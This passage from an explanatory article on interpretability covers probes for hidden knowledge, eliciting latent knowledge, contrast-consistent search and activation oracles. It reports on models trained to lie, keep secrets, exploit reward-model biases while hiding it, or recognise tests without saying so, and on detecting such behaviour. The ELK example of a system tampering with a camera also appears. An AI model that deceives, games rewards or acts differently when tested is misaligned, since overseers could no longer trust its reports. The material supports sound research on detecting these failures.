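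They then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes could predict which questions would produce more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at identifying questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. The signal may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty more than the truth of its answers.

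When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy improved on all three tasks they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. This is better evidence that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the probe has to choose between answers to the same question.

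Part of a probe's ability to predict a model's errors isn't specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. In most cases, probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can predict many outcomes by recognising questions that are hard for models in general.

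Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions where the two models differed. On two of three factual datasets, a model's own activations now gave an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. This held for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and three smaller ones. They found no advantage in mathematics. The activations therefore seem to contain some information specific to what each model can recall, but it accounts for a small part of the probe's success.

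The source of the signal may also differ between answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which studies 12 models including Llama-3-70B, proposes that the signal can depend on information flowing from the question to the answer or come from the generated answer itself. A probe that relies on the second kind of signal could flag a suspicious answer even if the model hasn't retrieved the right one.

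### The K score

For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues compare the scores of different answers to the same question. They call the result K:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. Suppose a model has five candidate answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The numbers in this example are invented.

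| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above "Melbourne" and "Perth" but below "Sydney", and it ranks "Canberra, ACT" above only "Perth". The correct answer ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so K is 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so its K is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call a perfect score K* and count a tie as a failure.

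K resembles AUROC, but AUROC is normally calculated over a whole dataset, so a probe can raise it by giving high scores to every answer to an easy question. This doesn't raise K, since raising all the scores for a question equally doesn't change their order.

On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. In the full definition, K is also averaged over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording to save computation.

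### What *Inside-Out* found

Gekhman and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. All four relations have specific answers that are hard to guess. For each question, they had the model generate one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions. A separate Qwen model then judged which answers were correct.

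A linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions had a higher average K than three scores from the output: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). This held in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, which was always P(True). This is a relative gap, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

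In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect answer even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. In some of these cases, the model might have generated a correct answer in slightly different words. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also counted the questions where none of the attempts was correct in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and the probe ranked the answers perfectly. These made up 7.2% of questions.

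The practical benefit was smaller. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing it. Picking a correct answer whenever the 1,000 samples included one would have reached 44.3%, so the probe also missed many correct answers that the models generated.

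### Does the gap show hidden knowledge?

The split described above makes it unlikely that the probe learned the test facts from its labels. Gekhman and colleagues also found that halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance, so 2,000 questions were enough, and that separate probes for each relation led to similar conclusions. They checked the judge by labelling 1,080 answers themselves. Its accuracy was above 99%, but high accuracy is easier to reach when about 60 answers are wrong for every right one. Of the answers the judge marked correct, 91% to 100% were correct, depending on the relation. A single mislabelled answer can change K*, so the figures for perfect rankings are less certain than the average K.

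A more serious objection is that the probe was trained on 2,000 examples of this task, while the output scores were untrained and P(True) used only an instruction. Part of the 40% could therefore come from training rather than from access to activations. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to train a classifier on the model's output probabilities, perhaps from several prompts. The definition seems to require such a comparison, since the probe must beat every score based on the output, and only three untrained scores were tested.

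Villuri and colleagues show that a model's output scores can contain much of the information a probe finds. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights classified all 1,200 conclusions as valid, although half were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The scores were biased towards "YES", and moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in an 8-billion-weight model.

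Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their finding doesn't account for the result in *Inside-Out*, because a constant bias towards "yes" doesn't affect K, which depends only on how P(True) ranks the answers. Their experiment also put the premises in the prompt, so it tested logical inference and not stored facts. Still, their finding suggests that a probe's advantage over a good output score may be small and should be measured again for larger models.

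The correct and incorrect answers may also differ in style. In training, the correct examples were the model's most probable answers, while the incorrect ones came from highly random sampling. The probe might have learned to prefer tidy, typical names, such as the reference answers that the researchers added. This effect may be small, because most of the sampled answers were probably tidy names too, since the prompt asked for nothing else. A classifier given only the answers would show whether style matters, and Villuri and colleagues list such a control among the steps that earlier work has not taken.

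A probe that passes these tests shows only that the model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one. The probe reads activations that the model computes after processing the proposed answer. A model might connect a book to its author only when its input contains both names. Similarly, a model can recognise answers to reverse questions even when it fails to produce them.

The model might also produce the facts in another context. All 1,000 samples came from the same question and a prompt that asked for the answer alone, so they provide little evidence about what the model would write after reasoning or when continuing a relevant article. The tests of encoding and recall showed that a model can fail a plain question and still reproduce the fact elsewhere. It is therefore safer to say that the knowledge is hidden from answers to this question than that the model can't express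 it.

All three models are small by current standards, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the cost of sampling and grading so many answers. Ashuach and colleagues (2026) and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) include larger models, but they examine whether a model's own answers are correct instead of measuring K. Their results support the claim that activations carry information about correctness in larger models, but don't show whether the 40% gap persists.

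## Reading out what a model treats as true

The probes described so far learn from answers that people have labelled as right or wrong. This works only where people know the answers, but a probe would be most useful where they don't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it has worked out even when nobody can check the report.

### What human labels can't teach

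Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that video correctly.

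An obvious remedy is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly about harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Whenever that person would be right, both reporters give the same answer, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when the person would be fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the labels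 contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator does.

This argument shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce, but they want a strategy for which they can't construct a plausible counterexample. One proposed fix is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without describing it.

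A similar problem affects probes on language models. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe may learn any property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Better data can rule out some of these alternatives but probably not all, because people can reliably label only statements whose truth is already settled.

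### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
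2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two sets of activations into p₊ and p₋, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the average of this loss:

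loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both texts 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25, so the probe can't achieve a low loss by giving 0.5 to everything. To answer a question, the researcher averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. In the first example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

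Swapping p₊ and p₋ for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so no CCS probe could score below 50%.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made them choose each option equally often. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as current chatbots.

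Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to get the models to continue the pattern. Most models weren't affected. In UnifiedQA, however, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in this model, the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even when its output became less reliable.

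### Features that satisfy the same loss

CCS would find truth if few other features had the same consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions has it. The loss is 0 whenever a probe gives 1 to one statement in a pair and 0 to the other. For example, suppose a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 to every question that mentions an animal, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 to every other question. For "Are cats mammals?" the loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + 0² = 0, and it is also 0 for all the other questions. The probe has a perfect score, but its outputs only show which questions mention an animal.

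The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could read such a feature from real activations, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They asked it whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead told the two random words apart perfectly.

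In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the review, again randomly positive or negative, from an expert called Alice. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could have been detecting whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

A third experiment avoids that problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The model had to name the topic of a passage after seeing worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gets those wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly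 stayed accurate, but this experiment still comes closest of them all to showing the human simulator.

CCS also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most and doesn't use consistency. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be truth in some datasets, but nothing in the methods ensures that it is.

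Levinstein and Herrmann found the problem without inserting any distraction. They trained CCS probes on simple factual sentences and their negations, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. One probe reached a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of only 56.8%. It gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though the subtraction step should have prevented this.

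One response is to add more consistency conditions, for instance for statements joined by "and", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They speculate that a model that predicts text from the internet probably benefits from representing what various groups and famous people believe, and that those beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, but people have to know the answers to provide the labels.

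### Models trained to make mistakes on cue

To test whether a probe can find the truth when a model's output is false, researchers need a model that gives false answers but has the information to give true ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by further training. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so it accepts 37 + 15 = 62. On reviews with "Bob" in the prompt, it calls a text positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers trained each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 such datasets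 separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The model answers the training prompts correctly, so a probe could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's answer. The two differ when Bob appears, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a person would be fooled.

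Mallen and colleagues measure success as a share of the difference between two reference probes:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in prompts with Alice. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the correct ones. Logistic regression on the activations of both statements in a contrast pair did best, recovering 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

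Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, whereas those in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the training distribution. CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This weakens the main reason for training without labels, which is being able to use questions that nobody can label.

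The results show that a model's activations can still contain the truth when its output is false. However, Bob's mistakes are artificial in ways that may help the probe. To produce the true sum with one digit changed, a model might well compute the true sum first. The same further training also taught the model to answer the same type of question correctly for Alice, which may have kept the correct answer easy to read from the activations. Training all the weights instead of a small add-on reduced the best method's result in the harder test from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model.

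It's also unclear whether a quirky model is answering falsely. Several of the prompts ask, for example, whether Bob thinks a certain city is the capital of a region. If Bob confuses capitals with the largest cities, "yes" can be an accurate answer even if the city isn't the capital. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can find the truth when the model's task is to give someone else's answer, but not whether it can do so when a model tells its users something it holds to be false.

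Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, comes closer to that case with 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief, which he verified in the reasoning they write before they answer. He first tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, that had only been prompted to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. But on the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when true and false cases count equally. The judge did well partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

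According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), earlier models trained for such tests often didn't treat their own outputs as false. If so, a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret. The 89% is best taken as evidence about one kind of false output.

### Whether one truth direction works everywhere

A linear probe classifies statements by their position along a single direction in activation space. Researchers call this a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones. If a model had the same truth direction for every subject and sentence form, a probe trained on questions with known answers could detect what the model treats as true when the answer is unknown.

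Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail when the statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and similar subjects. At the last layer, the probes classified new scientific statements with 82.6% accuracy. On negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, and it was 37.3% at two slightly earlier layers, both worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 52.6% and 60.1%.

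Bürger and colleagues (2024) replied in *Truth is universal* that a classifier can handle negation if it uses two directions. The first separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the second also separates them but with the sides reversed for negated statements. Their classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain part of the disagreement by probing every layer of a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion weights. They trained the probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on sentences of the same form. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they systematically classified true sentences as false. In the middle layers,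 the same type of probe worked well on both kinds of sentence.

At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for the direction that negation leaves unchanged. The two were equal at about 33% at layer 12, which *Truth is universal* had analysed, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation accounted for the larger share. Models therefore seem to need two directions to represent truth only at one stage of the computation.

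This doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers at the very end of the network. They also used an older model, more varied statements, and small neural networks instead of linear probes. Any of these differences could be responsible, and a fair comparison would change one at a time.

The main studies also differ in what they change between training and testing:

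| Study | Layers | Probe | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Last nine layers (three tested) | Neural network | Statements are negated | Worse than chance on scientific facts |
| Poulis and colleagues | All | Linear | Statements are negated | Reversed in early layers, accurate in middle ones |
| Haller and colleagues | Best of several | Linear and neural network | Wording becomes unusual, and the probe is retrained on it | Performance declines as the text becomes less familiar |
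| Mallen and colleagues | Earliest informative layer | Linear | The model gives false answers | Best probe recovers 89% of the gap |

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes, so their result is stronger evidence about the model than a probe's failure on new text. They found the same decline when they kept only questions the model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain it.

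Where a truth direction appears also depends on the type of question. Poulis and colleagues found one in the early to middle layers for simple facts about cities. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, it appeared in later layers, and probes transferred less well as the number of steps increased. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction and could improve transfer to factual questions. A study that probes one layer without such an instruction may therefore miss a direction that another study finds.

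In the extreme case, the truth directions for two tasks would be at right angles, and a probe for one would be useless for the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that directions can differ even between closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Training on many tasks may help to find what they have in common. Poulis and colleagues cite a study in which probes trained on single tasks didn't transfer, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better.

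Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Levinstein and Herrmann mention "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". A probe trained only on clearly true and clearly false statements will still give these a score, which may be meaningless. CCS makes this worse because its loss is lower for more confident scores, even when the model is uncertain. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Some researchers have responded by training probes with more than two categories.

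In some tests, probes work better on more capable models. With the quirky models, probes recovered a larger share of the gap in the harder test when the base model was more capable, and Cooney found the same trend for prompted lies. However, Haller and colleagues report that larger models in the Llama family may lose separability faster as wording becomes less familiar. These findings are compatible if larger models start with higher separability and then lose it faster.

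### When a representation counts as a belief

Even a reliable truth direction might not amount to a belief. Some critics argue that a language model can't have beliefs, even in principle, because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was optimised to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people keep track of many truths because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Representing truth may similarly help a model predict text, so Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

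In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on language models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, for example, but can't pay a model.

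**Accuracy** requires the representation to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with talk about whether it is raining and leave quantum computing for later. Existing probes meet this condition for simple facts. Accuracy can't be sufficient, because a probe that detects whether a claim is widely believed would also meet the condition.

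**Coherence** requires the representation to give the same score to a statement and its paraphrase, opposite scores to a statement and its negation, and sensible scores to combinations of statements. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. Some middle-layer probes handle negation well, but the results on unfamiliar wording count against a coherent representation. The "Banana" and "Shed" probes also show that one form of coherence isn't enough to establish that a probe reads out what the model treats as true.

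**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. No study discussed here has found a single direction that works for facts, counting and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for more complicated methods, so a rule that predicted which layer to read for each type of statement would count. Truth directions for arithmetic appear in later layers, which could fit such a rule, but nobody has yet shown a rule that works in general.

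**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as a person relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can make accurate forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, because he invests according to his own. A probe could likewise extract the truth from activations without finding anything that guides the model.

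A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Marks and Tegmark did this by shifting activations along a candidate truth direction while a model judged whether statements were true. Such tests show that the model makes some use of the representation, but only on a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test, in which the researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using the representation to give advice.

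The best probe for reading the truth may not be the best for changing the model's output. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between the average activations of true and false statements had a much stronger effect on the output than the direction found by logistic regression, even though logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered more of the gap.

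## Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and an investigator often doesn't know what to look for. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes replied in Russian to prompts entirely in English. Researchers could have trained probes for a dozen possible causes without thinking of the right one. A plain-language description of the activations might reveal something they hadn't thought to look for.

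### The logit lens and Patchscopes

The simplest method of this kind is the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to earlier layers. It is named after logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Merullo and colleagues used it on GPT-2 and saw the prediction change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" across layers. The method needs no training and no question, but it only ranks single tokens, and no single token could express that a model treats the user as a native Russian speaker.

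Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) can produce phrases and sentences. A researcher saves the activation of one token, writes a second prompt such as "The name of the city is", and inserts the saved activation while a model processes that prompt. The model then continues the text. If the same model produces the activation and continues the prompt, this needs no training either. But *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) explains that the usual scoring is generous. Researchers insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the right answer, so the method gets 32 attempts on a model with 32 layers.

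### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models specifically to answer questions about activations. Their oracle is a copy of the target model, the model under study, with a small set of added weights. It works in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the residual stream at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and a question. With three vectors from a film review, it could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
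3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

   new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

4. Let the oracle finish its computation and write an answer.

‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different sources can have very different lengths, and this rescaling gives them all the same strength.

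The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target model had instructions to act in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the third, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. This third task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

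Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. When the secret was a word that the model could hint at but not say, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For a coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only the model's text on two of three such tasks and did worse on the third.

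An oracle will usually give an answer even if the activations don't contain one. Asking repeatedly helps to identify such guesses. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free text. They recommend scoring each possible answer directly if the researcher can list the answers beforehand.

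Oracles can also be biased towards one answer. When Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect a model telling users what they wanted to hear, its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Using the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead gave an AUROC of 0.83. For questions with two named options, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts the options in both orders and averages the scores.

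### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle still needs a question, and the question may suggest an answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which describes a method without questions. It uses two further copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

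loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The idea is that a text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation must contain much of the same information. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / loss from always guessing the average activation

If the loss is 0.2 and always guessing the average would give 0.8, the pair explains 75% of the variance.

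Without further training, a copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and describe what a language model would probably use to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Next, the verbaliser wrote several texts for each activation, and training made the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learned from the same texts. This raised the variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

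The loss doesn't require the text to be meaningful to people, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In the Russian case, the explanations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data with prompts translated into English but replies left in their original language.

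Researchers can also use edited explanations to change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. This is evidence that the explanation reflected, at least in part, something the model used.

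The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for every activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Unstated test awareness and an auditing game

Anthropic has used the method to look for signs that a model treats a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

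To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a grader model check each token's explanation for references to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if the grader found such a reference in even one explanation, so rare errors could affect the result. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware. Errors are unlikely to be that common in all kinds of transcripts, because the figure for ordinary use is low, but they may be more common on text that looks like an exam.

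Nobody can observe directly whether the model takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Steering the model towards representations of testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from them lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. In a blackmail test, however, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, so it is better for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. For SWE-bench, the grader also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as signs that the model suspected a test, but a model could recognise a familiar type of problem without inferring that it is being tested.

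The auditing game measures success more definitely because the researchers know the right answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent then had to find the underlying motive. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and without access to the training data, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools.

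The agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer: at a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change seems reasonable for the task, but it may have favoured the new method.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which developed both the models and the method. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements because they don't have access to the activations of Claude models, but Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so others can test the method on those models.

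### Invented details

One explanation of the carrot couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the released autoencoders. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations. These figures overstate the share of false claims, because a claim about what the model might write next can be accurate without support in the text so far. When the researchers trained three autoencoders themselves, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente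 and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

The same explanations were still informative enough for a judge model, given only an explanation, to pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. False details may even help reconstruction. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave the name "Tracy Ellzell", and the similar ending may have helped the reconstructor.

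Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation accurately. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this. The true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

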